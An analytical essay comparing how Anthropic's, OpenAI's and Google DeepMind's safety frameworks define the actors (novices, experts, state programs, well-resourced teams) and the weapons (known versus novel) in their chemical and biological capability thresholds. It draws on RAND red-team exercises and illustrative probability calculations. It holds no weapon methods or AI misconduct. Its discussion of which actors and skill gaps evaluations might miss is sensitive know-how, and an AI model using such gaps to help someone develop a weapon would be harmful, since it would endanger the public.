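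OpenAI has begun to test for such ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the system card's description of two exploratory evaluations of scientific originality. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the other, it must invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their novelty separately from their accuracy. Both concern abilities that a model might supply to an expert who lacks them, but neither includes an expert working with the model.

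For the same system card, OpenAI invited "two leading experts in pandemic science" to look for sensitive ideas in a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that did not refuse. OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, in imitation of an adversary "lacking specialized knowledge", so they used their expertise to judge the answers but not to write the prompts. They found the model weak at open-ended thinking about threats and said that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative. Their findings are reassuring about what a novice might stumble on, but much less informative about the Critical clause, under which an expert would use their own knowledge to write the prompts.

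The distinction may soon matter in practice. GPT-6.2 remained at High in biology, but Zvi quotes OpenAI as "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" there, with four scenarios in development. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements when it had the model run a simulated laboratory, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. The simulation brings testing closer to laboratory work, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result on it would count as "concerning uplift".

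## State programs and well-resourced teams

State programs and well-funded teams already have money, equipment or trained scientists, so a model has to provide something scarcer than basic instruction to help them much. Fewer developers have set thresholds for such actors than for novices. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum noted that only some frameworks had thresholds beyond the one for non-experts. Anthropic had added such a threshold in March 2025 and has since reworded it twice, changing the actor each time.

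### Anthropic's state programs

The threshold first appeared as CBRN-4 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March. A model reached this threshold if it could substantially uplift the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic gave examples of such uplift: "novel weapons design, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatic reduction in technical barriers".

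The word "state" excluded companies, sects and criminal groups, however rich. The words in brackets largely defined the program's level of skill, since testers were to assume that it already employed experts in the relevant field. "Moderately resourced" was much less specific, because Anthropic gave no budget or headcount, and a sum that a large military power would consider moderate could exceed a small country's entire research budget.

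In this version, the experts were the people the model helped. A model could meet the threshold by substantially accelerating their work, even if they would eventually have succeeded without it. For instance, a program that would have needed ten years might finish in six.

Anthropic expected a model at this level to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet written. But it said the ASL-4 security standard would protect the model's weights from theft by "state-level adversaries", whereas ASL-3 covered only non-state adversaries.

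### From state programs to expert-backed teams

The wording stood for almost eleven months, until Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. That version set the threshold at the ability to significantly help "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" make or obtain and then deploy exceptionally destructive chemical or biological weapons.

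The state program was the only actor in the 2025 threshold. The February wording includes the expert-backed team only as an example of a threat actor, a term that covers anyone who might use such a weapon. Read literally, the wording also applies to a model that helps a lone beginner, although such a model would almost certainly have helped a team first. "Expert-backed" is also looser than "with relevant expert teams", because a retired professor who answers a team's questions by email could be said to back the team without joining it.

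Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold in the same revision. Hardly anyone except states can obtain the materials and plants that nuclear weapons require, so the two changes fit together, although the policy does not connect them.

Another threshold in the policy covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development. For such models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their models will not noticeably raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if a leading state supports the users. Anthropic's own evaluations for that threshold currently cover only AI research, so none of the thresholds seems to lead it to test whether a model helps a government's nuclear program.

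Anthropic also changed its planned safeguards for models at the upper weapons threshold. It now plans protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", applied to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger security, roughly the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale, but doesn't promise to achieve this alone. A year earlier, Anthropic had expected to need state-level security for its own models at this threshold.

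### The specialist whom the model replaces

Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, and the changelog of the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists no further change to it. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains that a "well-resourced team" could use such a model to carry out the whole process, from design to deployment, instead of having to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

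| Version | Who receives the help | Where the expert is | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs | On the program's staff | Substantially uplift weapons development |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | Behind the team | Significantly help |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Missing from the team | Substitute for the expert |

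The expert has thus changed from the person the model helps to the person it replaces, so tests need a further comparison. Testers can find out whether a model significantly helps a team by comparing the team's results with and without it. To find out whether the model can substitute for a specialist, they also need to know what the same team would achieve with the specialist.

The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success alone, 8% with the model and 20% with a leading specialist. The model quadruples the team's chance, which most people would call significant help, but it adds only 6 of the 18 percentage points that the specialist would add. The model would probably meet the February threshold but not the May one. Anthropic does not specify how close a model's help must come to the specialist's.

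The new wording also fits some actors badly. A state program that already employs two of the world's leading specialists does not need to recruit another, so a model that saves it several years of work is not filling in for a specialist it lacked. Under the 2025 wording, that saving could have been enough to meet the threshold. However, Anthropic has clearly included private groups in the threshold, and many of them would struggle to hire such a specialist at any price.

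The only reason Anthropic gave for the revision was "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how. Anthropic did not explain what was wrong with the February wording, but the new wording suggests that "significantly help" was too broad a description of the danger. If scarce expertise is the main barrier, a model that merely saves a competent team some time leaves that barrier in place.

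The argument depends on expertise being the main barrier, but Anthropic's policy gives no evidence that it is. If teams more often fail because they can't get materials or carry out the practical work, a model could replace the specialist's advice and still make little difference to the outcome. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring that the team be able to complete the whole process, so a model would not meet the threshold if it gave excellent advice but the team still could not produce anything.

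### Millions of dollars, recent doctorates and hundreds of specialists

Anthropic describes the team in a footnote, giving the example of a program with "millions of dollars" to spend and the support of recent doctoral graduates of leading universities around the world. The earlier Anthropic wordings quoted here do not specify a budget or level of education for the upper threshold.

"Millions" conveys the order of magnitude. A group with $3 million fits and one with $50,000 doesn't, but Anthropic sets no upper limit and does not say how long the money has to last. The change from "moderately resourced" in older versions to "well-resourced" is misleading, because a moderately resourced state weapons program might easily have more than a few million dollars. The newer wording may therefore describe an actor with less money.

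Testers can infer from the doctorates that the team has scientific training but probably not much experience. Anthropic doesn't specify how many doctorate holders there are, how recently they graduated or what they studied, though it presumably means a relevant science. They give the team "support", so they could be full-time members or occasional advisers. Many people would call them experts, so the team in the current threshold can include experts and still lack the expertise that matters, which only the leading specialists have.

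A model might replace a specialist for a team with research training, whose members can judge its advice and carry it out, but still be of little use to a team of beginners with the same budget.

Anthropic adds that it is concerned with teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". A model useful only to fifty of the world's best scientists working together would presumably not meet the threshold. But people can disagree about what is realistic, and Anthropic names no group, past or present, as an example of such a team.

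Another footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of the "small number" of specialists. The number matters because it affects how easily a team could recruit one. If one specialist in a thousand would knowingly join a weapons project, the expected number of willing recruits among 300 specialists is 0.3, and most teams would find nobody. Among 30,000, the expected number is 30, and a team with money could probably hire one. A model that replaces the expertise therefore removes a serious obstacle when there are 300 specialists, but a minor one when there are 30,000.

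Anthropic does not say whether it means hundreds of people altogether or hundreds in each field. The difference matters if a project needs specialists from three fields, and so does whether the model has to replace one of them or all three. The threshold refers to recruiting "one" specialist, but also to completing the entire job. If the model could replace only one of the three, the team still could not finish the job, so the model would probably have to cover every kind of scarce expertise the team lacked. For the comparison without the model, a final footnote suggests assuming a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

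### Google DeepMind's move from skill to resources

Google DeepMind first defined its actors by skill. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, of 17 May 2024, had two levels for biological threats. "Bio amateur enablement" covered models that significantly enabled a "non-expert" to develop known threats, and "Bio expert enablement" covered models that significantly enabled "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" to develop novel ones.

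Google DeepMind introduces the doctorate with "i.e.", which makes it a definition, whereas Anthropic uses "e.g." to give an undergraduate degree as an example. Google DeepMind's rule is easy to apply but crude, because it doesn't name a field. Read literally, it counts a historian with a doctorate as an expert, but not an experienced virology technician without one. Neither level mentions money.

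In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* replaced both levels with a single one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the new level if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and thereby substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Dual-use protocols are procedures with both beneficial and harmful uses.

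Google DeepMind removed the expert level in this revision, so help for highly trained people no longer counted separately unless they had few resources. In a footnote to the table, the company explained why it had removed a threshold for autonomous models, but not why it had removed the one for experts.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September, assumes better-resourced actors than before, describing them as "low to medium resourced". A model reaches the capability level if it gives them uplift "in reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April, keeps this wording.

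Describing a group by its resources can be reasonable, because its members' training may vary too much for a single qualification to fit, and money can buy equipment and sometimes skill. But resources are a poor guide to what the model has to contribute. Three virologists with $100,000 need very different help from three accountants with the same budget. The 2024 framework would have counted the virologists as experts if they had doctorates, but not the accountants. Under the wording Google DeepMind has used since 2025, both groups are the same kind of actor.

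### What "medium" settles

Google DeepMind added a glossary in version 3.1 of its framework that explains the thresholds and assessments but not "medium resourced". The framework gives no figures for the term and doesn't specify whether resources include staff, equipment and time as well as money. It also gives no scale for judging what counts as medium, though five million dollars is a large sum for a sect and a very small one for a state.

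Google DeepMind may define the actors in its "reference scenarios." It says it has developed specific scenarios for each area of risk, and a scenario for a weapons attack would be hard to write without deciding who carries it out. But the framework does not describe the scenarios, so staff may have a more exact definition than outsiders do, as with Anthropic's confidential list of capabilities.

"Medium" also sets a kind of upper limit, since Google DeepMind has no corresponding level for highly resourced actors. A model that helped only well-resourced state programs would not reach the threshold, however much it helped them. Google DeepMind writes that low to medium resourced actors "would be likely to experience the most CBRN uplift", which may be why it has no higher level. Helping a well-resourced program could still add more harm if its weapon were far more destructive.

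In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added an earlier warning level, which it calls a Tracked Capability Level. The actor and the reference scenarios are the same, but the model need only create a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Staff then assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a governance body has to find that risk acceptable before external release. Staff do not have to prepare the safety case that the company requires at the higher level.

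A team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new tracked level but found the boundary unclear. Their post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, argues that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework does not explain the difference. The criticism is fair, although the levels also differ in a smaller way. The higher level refers to additional expected harm, which combines how likely an attack is with how bad it would be, while the tracked level refers to a material risk of an attack. Google DeepMind could also have assigned the lower level to poorer actors and the higher one to richer actors, which would have required it to define where "low" ends and "medium" begins. The new level does not help define either word.

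### RAND's attacker classes

Google DeepMind gives one more clue to what "medium" means in its framework, writing that low to medium resourced actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model "at the level of OC3 groups as defined by RAND". OC3 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" by staffing, skill, time and budget.

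OC1 is roughly one person with general computer security skills, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a similar person with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3, which includes cybercrime syndicates, is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 is about a hundred people with a year and up to $10 million, and OC5 is about a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion.

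RAND wrote these descriptions for people who try to steal model weights, not for people who work on weapons. Ten experienced hackers with $1 million might not know how to run a laboratory, and an excellent chemistry group might be unable to break into a company's servers. Google DeepMind's remark therefore suggests an upper limit on how good its threshold actors are likely to be at theft, but it doesn't imply that they have less than $1 million to spend on a weapon.

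In version 3.1, the company raised its recommended security for the weapons threshold, adding measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", but it still defined the threshold actor as having low to medium resources. This is consistent if the thief and the weapon-maker are different people. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a much poorer group could then run the model without its safeguards.

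RAND's figures do not apply to weapons, but a developer could describe a weapons team in the same form. Anthropic's footnote already gives a rough budget and level of training, but not the number of people or the time they have. A hypothetical threshold in RAND's style might describe a team of five scientists who completed relevant doctorates in the past three years, with $5 million and two years to work. Two groups of testers would recruit much the same people from that description, but they might not from "a well-resourced team" or "medium resourced actors".

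One objection to exact figures is that they would be arbitrary, because real groups come in every size. A developer might also pick figures that its next model would not meet, or argue that a model was safe because it helped only teams of six. RAND reduces the problem by treating its figures as rough and including less capable attackers in the same class. A developer could likewise state that its threshold covers any team of about the stated size or smaller. It would still have to choose the figures, but outsiders could then dispute them.

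### A wealthy sect and a poor state

Two hypothetical groups illustrate how much a framework's wording matters. One is a sect with $5 million, no government ties, and three members who recently earned doctorates in biology at leading universities. The other is a poor country's state program with $500,000 a year and twelve scientists, who hold doctorates from the national university and have worked in government laboratories for decades. Neither group includes a world-leading specialist.

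| Threshold | Sect | State program |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Excluded | Open |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Included | Included |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Included | Open |
| Google DeepMind, expert level, May 2024 | Included | Included |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Probably excluded | Open |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026 | Open | Probably included |

Anthropic's 2025 threshold excluded the sect because it was not a state. The state program had the required experts, but someone would have had to judge whether $500,000 a year was "moderate" for a state. Both groups clearly qualified under the February 2026 threshold, because each would count as a threat actor whether or not it resembled the example.

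The sect matches the team in Anthropic's current footnote almost exactly. The state program is harder to classify because it has less money and its scientists are neither recent graduates nor trained at top international universities. But they have spent decades in laboratories and may be more useful than the sect's three biologists. A government can also provide buildings, import permits and protection from the police, which don't appear in the program's budget. Testers could include the program for these reasons, since the footnote gives only an example, but they could also exclude it because it has less money than the team in that example.

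Google DeepMind's 2024 expert level included both groups, because all fifteen people have doctorates. The program's budget is low for a state but substantial for a private group, so it is unclear whether the program was "low-resourced" under the company's February 2025 wording. The program probably fell within the wider range that the company adopted that September.

The sect may have too much money to be covered by any threshold Google DeepMind has used since 2024. Often this would not matter, because a model that helped the sect would also help poorer groups, and so would reach the threshold anyway. But a model might be useful only to people who have research training and can afford expensive equipment. If such a model helped the sect a great deal and poorer groups not at all, it would reach the threshold only if Google DeepMind regards $5 million as "medium".

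## One person or a team

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not state how many people make up the actors in their capability thresholds, so readers have to infer the number from the nouns used to describe those actors.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower weapons threshold, October 2024 to July 2026 | "individuals or groups" | One or more |
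| Anthropic, upper weapons threshold, since May 2026 | "a well-resourced team" | At least two |
| OpenAI, High, December 2023 | "anyone with basic training" | One |
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | "'novice' actors" | Open |
| OpenAI, Critical, 2023 and 2025 | "an expert" | One |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "a low-resourced actor" | Open |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Open |

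### Individuals, groups and actors

Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that help either individuals or groups. A model that could help five graduates working together, but no graduate working alone, would meet it. Anthropic's announcement of the 2024 revision, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, mentions only "someone with a basic technical background", which would exclude that model.

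Anthropic recommends safeguards that cover larger groups as the thresholds rise. At the lower weapons threshold, the developer's safety argument covers only "individual users and relatively small teams". At the upper one, the safeguards should hold even against "well-resourced and -staffed" actors. For automated research, the argument should cover every "user or team of users". A model that helped only a group of sixty graduates would meet the lower threshold, but the recommended argument might not cover that group, because sixty people are hardly a "relatively small" team.

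OpenAI refers to "novice" actors in the plural, which could mean either that the model must enable novices individually or that enabling several who work together is enough. OpenAI's explanation in brackets, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", favours the first reading. But the company describes the resulting risk as more terror attacks by "non-state actors", a term that includes organisations.

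"An expert" is clearly one person, though OpenAI doesn't say whether that person has staff. If developing a new threat required both a virologist and an engineer, a model that helped them only as a pair would fall outside the literal wording.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" in both the 2023 and 2025 versions of its framework. "Unilateral" means acting without anyone else's agreement, so it could describe a lone hacker or a government. The High threshold for cybersecurity mentions no actor. When OpenAI reused most of that threshold in its governance framework of May 2026, it added that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". It did not explain the addition or define "small".

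"Actor" can mean a person or an organisation, so Google DeepMind's change from the singular to the plural is probably not significant. The company's only indication of an actor's size is a comparison with RAND's OC3 class of about ten hackers, and that comparison concerns theft of the model.

### Pooling skills

Suppose that a task needs four skills and that each novice has a 20% chance of having any one of them. Suppose also that the skills are independent, so that having one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have another. The chance that one novice has all four is

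0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

A team of five needs only one member with each skill. The chance that all five lack a given skill is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328, so the chance that the team has it is about 0.672. The chance that the team has all four is

(1 − 0.8⁵)⁴ ≈ 0.204, or 20%.

The five team members are about 128 times as likely to have all four skills between them as the lone novice is to have all four, although none of them is better trained than the novice. If the same five people worked separately, the chance that at least one of them had all four skills would be only 0.8%.

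Now suppose that a model supplies some of the skills perfectly to anyone who asks.

| Skills supplied by the model | One novice has the rest | Team of five has the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 20% |
| One | 0.8% | 30% |
| Two | 4% | 45% |
| Three | 20% | 67% |
| Four | 100% | 100% |

The first skill multiplies the novice's chance by five and the team's by only about one and a half, but it adds ten percentage points to the team's chance and less than one to the novice's. Anthropic's threshold ("significantly help") and OpenAI's ("meaningful counterfactual assistance") don't specify which of these measures to use.

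Most of the increase in the novice's chance of success comes when the model supplies the last of the four skills. If testers worked only with lone novices, they could see almost nobody succeed with a model that supplied two of the skills, even though the same model would more than double a team's chances.

The team's chances also depend on which skill the model supplies. If only 1% of novices have the fourth skill, the team's chance of covering all four falls to 1.5%. A model that supplies that skill raises the chance to 30%, while one that supplies a common skill raises it to only about 2%. A lone novice still has less than a 1% chance even when the model supplies the rare skill, because the other three are missing. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to describe a team in the threshold about scarce expertise, since a team is more likely to have the other skills.

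### Where the calculation breaks down

Skills are rarely independent in practice, since someone who has learned one laboratory technique has often learned others. This overlap helps the lone novice most. At the extreme, if people have either all four skills or none, the novice's chance rises to 20% and the team's to 67%, so the team's advantage shrinks from 128 times to a little over three times.

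Friends who took the same course may also have the same gaps. If all five people have identical skills, the team's chance falls from 20% to 0.16%, the same as one person's. A leader who recruits people for the missing skills could raise it well above 20%.

A team with the necessary skills can still fail if its members don't coordinate their work, for example because nobody notices that two parts of a plan don't fit together. But a team can repeat failed steps faster. If a step works three times in ten and each person has time for three attempts, one person has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. Five people have a 99.5% chance, provided that the failures are due to chance and not a mistake they all share.

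A plan is easier to keep secret when one person works alone. If each person has a 10% chance of giving it away, one person has a 90% chance of keeping it secret and a team of five has a 59% chance. In this example, the chance of exposure per person would have to be 70% to cancel the benefit of pooling skills. A model might replace a recruit who could have gone to the police, but the user then has to discuss the project with a system that its developer may be monitoring.

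A model can supply labour as well as skill. In 2023 OpenAI compared the effect of a moderately persuasive model to "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". One person running many copies of a model may be able to do much of a team's work, particularly in cybersecurity, where the work is done on computers. This labour is also getting cheaper. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token.

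When OpenAI decides which risks to track under its framework, it asks whether existing tools could already cause the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that used to need a team would therefore count as new if one person could now carry it out. But OpenAI doesn't repeat this test in its capability thresholds.

### RAND's three-person cells

Evidence from real teams is scarce. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which researchers played attackers in cells of three. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction and a private military company. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed language models.

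Each of these twelve cells had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models, so that each cell would have the mix of skills that the five novices in the calculation could get only by luck.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. The cells with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52, a difference well within chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to base an effective attack on. With only twelve cells, the exercise could have missed a moderate effect. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a model lowering the score by a little over a point to raising it by most of a point.

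RAND added three cells to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models but lacked either biological or operational experience. It scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen cells. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers and concluded that team composition appeared to matter more than access to a model.

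The top cell's ranking is uncertain because only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion after which the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put the top cell below the best of the original cells, which scored 5.11. RAND also did not run versions of the three extra cells without a model, so their scores do not measure uplift.

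Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly concluded that who is on the team probably matters more than whether it has a language model. The exercise didn't test the effect of team size. Every cell had three members, so nobody can tell from the results whether a team of three does better than one person or worse than a larger team. Walsh contrasts the exercise with an OpenAI study whose participants worked alone, but the two also differed in their tasks and scoring, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork.

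The result about models is now mainly of historical interest, because RAND tested models available in summer 2023, one of which refused many detailed questions. RAND has since published a different view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

### Is a group of novices still a novice?

Anthropic's lower threshold includes groups and its upper one describes a team, so the two actors must differ in something other than the number of people. The word "groups" sets no size limit, so one can argue that the difference disappears once the group is large enough. A hundred graduates who each contribute $20,000 have $2 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" in Anthropic's footnote on well-resourced teams. They are also almost certain to have all four skills in the original example between them, and there is a 63% chance that at least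 one of them has a skill found in only 1% of novices.

People can pool only the skills they have. If basic training doesn't provide a certain skill, a hundred people with basic training will lack it too. RAND's report, for example, attributes the failure of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological weapons to a poor understanding of the bacterium. The recent doctorates in Anthropic's footnote therefore mark a real difference between its two actors, because research training provides skills that a group of graduates may lack, however large it is.

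The need for secrecy also makes a team of a hundred graduates unlikely. If each member had a 10% chance of exposing the plan, it would have about a 0.003% chance of staying secret. A cult or company that exists for another purpose could avoid this problem by telling only a few members, but then only those few could knowingly pool their skills.

The reply is convincing for small groups and for skills that novices lack, but weaker for skills that are only uncommon among them, since a group can add members who have those skills. It also describes the groups before they have a model. If the model supplies the research skills, five graduates with $3 million may be able to do much of what five recent doctorate holders with the same money can do, even though only the graduates have "basic technical backgrounds".

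## Which actor is paired with known weapons and which with novel ones

Under OpenAI's current framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, and the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic has divided its thresholds in a similar way since February 2026, but with a well-resourced team instead of an expert. Earlier versions of both frameworks covered combinations of actor and threat that the current versions omit.

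### The thresholds on a grid

The table sorts the two companies' thresholds by actor and weapon, starting with Anthropic's version 2.0 and OpenAI's beta. "Lower" and "upper" refer to Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, and the last row includes state programs.

| Actor | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | OpenAI High, 2023 and 2025; OpenAI Critical, 2023 (for "anyone"); Anthropic lower, since October 2024 | OpenAI High, 2023; Anthropic lower, October 2024 to February 2026 |
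| Expert | OpenAI Medium, 2023 | OpenAI High, 2023; OpenAI Critical, 2023 and 2025 |
| Well-resourced team | Anthropic upper, March 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic upper, since March 2025 |

The entries for novices with novel weapons depend on a literal reading. OpenAI's 2023 beta referred to people with basic training creating "a CBRN threat", but included the word "known" in the clauses for existing experts and for "anyone". Anthropic's version 2.0, quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, similarly covered help with "CBRN weapons" without limiting them to known ones.

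In April 2025, OpenAI added the word "known" to its clause about novices and deleted the Medium level. As a result, it no longer has a threshold for helping experts with known weapons or novices with novel ones. OpenAI also stopped counting help for experts with new but weak threats, so its threshold for experts now covers only some novel weapons.

Anthropic dropped a different pairing, that of a capable team with a known weapon. Its 2025 threshold for state programs covered known weapons as well as novel ones, because it gave both novel weapons design and the acceleration of existing processes as examples of uplift. Version 3.0 titles its two thresholds "Non-novel" and "Novel chemical/biological weapons production", and neither is specific to that pairing.

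Anthropic made this division almost entirely in the titles. Neither definition in version 3.0 specifies whether the weapon is known or new. The upper one covered helping threat actors "create/obtain" a weapon, and only a weapon that already exists can be obtained. Since May 2026 the upper definition has included the word "novel", but it describes the development, not the weapon.

### More attackers or a new kind of attack

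OpenAI explains the pairing through the risks it associates with each level. At High, it expects a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks with known threats. Some specialists can presumably make these weapons already, so the model gives more people an existing ability. At Critical, OpenAI is concerned about a weapon that nobody can make now and against which there are "few available societal safeguards". OpenAI also distinguishes existing risks from new ones in its general definitions of the two levels.

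As early as 2023, OpenAI's argument included the claim that defences such as vaccines are "much weaker or nonexistent" against catastrophic new threats. The company now plans to respond to a Critical model partly by contributing to pandemic preparedness, which would help even if someone developed such a threat without the model.

Some invented numbers show how the four combinations of novices and experts with known and novel weapons compare. Suppose that novices make ten attempts a year and experts make 0.2, or one every five years. Suppose also that a successful attack kills 1,000 people with a known weapon and two million with a novel one. If a model raises everyone's chance of success by five percentage points with known weapons and by one point with novel weapons, it adds the following expected deaths a year:

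| Actor | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 500 | 10 × 0.01 × 2,000,000 = 200,000 |
| Experts | 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.2 × 0.01 × 2,000,000 = 4,000 |

Of these pairings, helping experts with known weapons adds the least risk, which is a reason not to set a threshold for it. Helping novices with novel weapons adds by far the most, so a framework can safely omit that pairing only if another threshold would apply first.

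The low figure for experts depends on the assumption that they rarely try. If they made ten attempts a year, they would add as many deaths with known weapons as novices do.

### The expert with a known weapon

Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model that scored Medium, so deleting that level removed few restrictions. But without it, the framework no longer marks the point at which a model begins to help experts with known weapons. The next threshold, High, concerns help to novices and is harder to reach, because a novice needs more help than an expert. A model, especially one built for specialists, could therefore be useful to experts for some time before OpenAI had to add safeguards.

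A known weapon can also be extremely dangerous. OpenAI uses the CDC's Class A agents as its standard of severity for new threats, and those agents are already known. A model that helped an expert produce one of them would not reach Critical through the expert clause, because the agent would not be new. It would reach High only if it could also help novices.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this gap in its template for frontier safety frameworks. Its proposed threshold covers models that can "uplift experts to develop a top-severity chemical or biological weapon", whether or not the weapon is new.

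The choice between novelty and severity depends on how much existing defences help. If vaccines, treatments and controls on materials greatly limit what someone can do with a known agent, OpenAI has good reason to treat new agents separately. If those defences are patchy, a known agent may be nearly as dangerous as a new one, and METR's wording fits the risk better. Testers using METR's wording also don't have to decide what counts as new, though they still have to decide what counts as "top-severity".

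Anthropic's thresholds raise the same problem because neither covers experts working on known weapons. Suppose a model greatly speeds up a team of experienced scientists working on a known weapon, but gives advice that people with basic technical backgrounds cannot follow. It would not meet the lower threshold, which describes people with those backgrounds, or the upper one, which now concerns novel development. Under the 2025 wording, it would have met the upper threshold if the team belonged to a moderately resourced state program.

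### The novice with a novel weapon

The pairing of novices with novel weapons matters less, despite the large number in the table. A model that could guide a novice to a highly dangerous new weapon could almost certainly do the same for an expert, so it would already have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. It would also meet Anthropic's upper threshold, because a well-resourced team could do at least as much with the model as a novice could.

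OpenAI's wording leaves out a novice who develops a new but weak threat, because High requires a "known" threat and Critical requires a "highly dangerous" one. In practice, a model that could help a novice do this would probably also help novices with known threats, which are already documented, and so would reach High anyway.

### Where "known" ends and "novel" begins

Neither company defines "known" or "novel" in its thresholds. An agent is clearly known if scientists have described it in detail, and clearly novel if nobody has made or described it. OpenAI narrows "known" slightly by referring to "known reference-class threats", which suggests standard examples that specialists would recognise. In its clause on models that work without people, it writes "regulated or novel" instead. Testers can check official lists to see whether an agent is regulated, but a documented agent that is not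 on any list would be neither regulated nor novel.

Some agents are hard to classify as known or novel. An agent that one government has developed in secret is known to a few people but new to everyone else. A newly discovered natural disease is new to science, but nobody designed it. In early 2020, people called the virus behind COVID-19 the "novel coronavirus" in this sense. Anthropic's current threshold refers to "agent design", so it probably excludes natural discoveries. OpenAI's phrase "novel threat vector" is broader and could include an unprecedented use of a known agent, although its only example is a new agent.

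A modified version of a known agent could fall on either side, depending on the test:

- By identity, it is known as long as specialists would still call it the same agent.
- By effect, it is novel if the change makes it much more harmful or defeats existing defences.
- By the work involved, it is novel if somebody had to design the change.

The effect of a change to a weapon matters most for OpenAI's argument, because that argument rests on the lack of defences. Anthropic emphasises design and scarce expertise, which fits better with judging a change by the work involved. The two tests give different results for a change that takes a great deal of skill but makes little difference to the harm.

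It seems most sensible to judge whether a modified agent is novel by the effect of the change, because a trivial change should not turn a known threat into a new one. However, evaluators cannot safely make the agent to test what the change does, so they have to rely on expert judgement. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that helps only experts, and only with a modified agent, reaches Critical if the agent counts as novel and highly dangerous, but reaches no level if the agent counts as known.

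A new weapon becomes known once someone has published or used it, and a model that helps novices copy it can then reach the High threshold. So the same weapon can move from one threshold to another even if the framework doesn't change.

### How much harm the weapon must threaten

Anthropic measures the harm in its upper threshold against COVID-19. In February 2026, the threshold required a weapon with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since the May revision, it has referred to "catastrophic harm", which Anthropic explains in a footnote as consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

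The required harm therefore fell. In the same revision, the required help rose from significantly helping threat actors to substituting for scarce specialists. Four hypothetical models show the combined result:

| What the model does for a well-resourced team | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps with a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not met | Not met |
| Significantly helps with a new weapon far more harmful than COVID-19 | Met | Not met |
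| Replaces the specialist for a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not met | Met |
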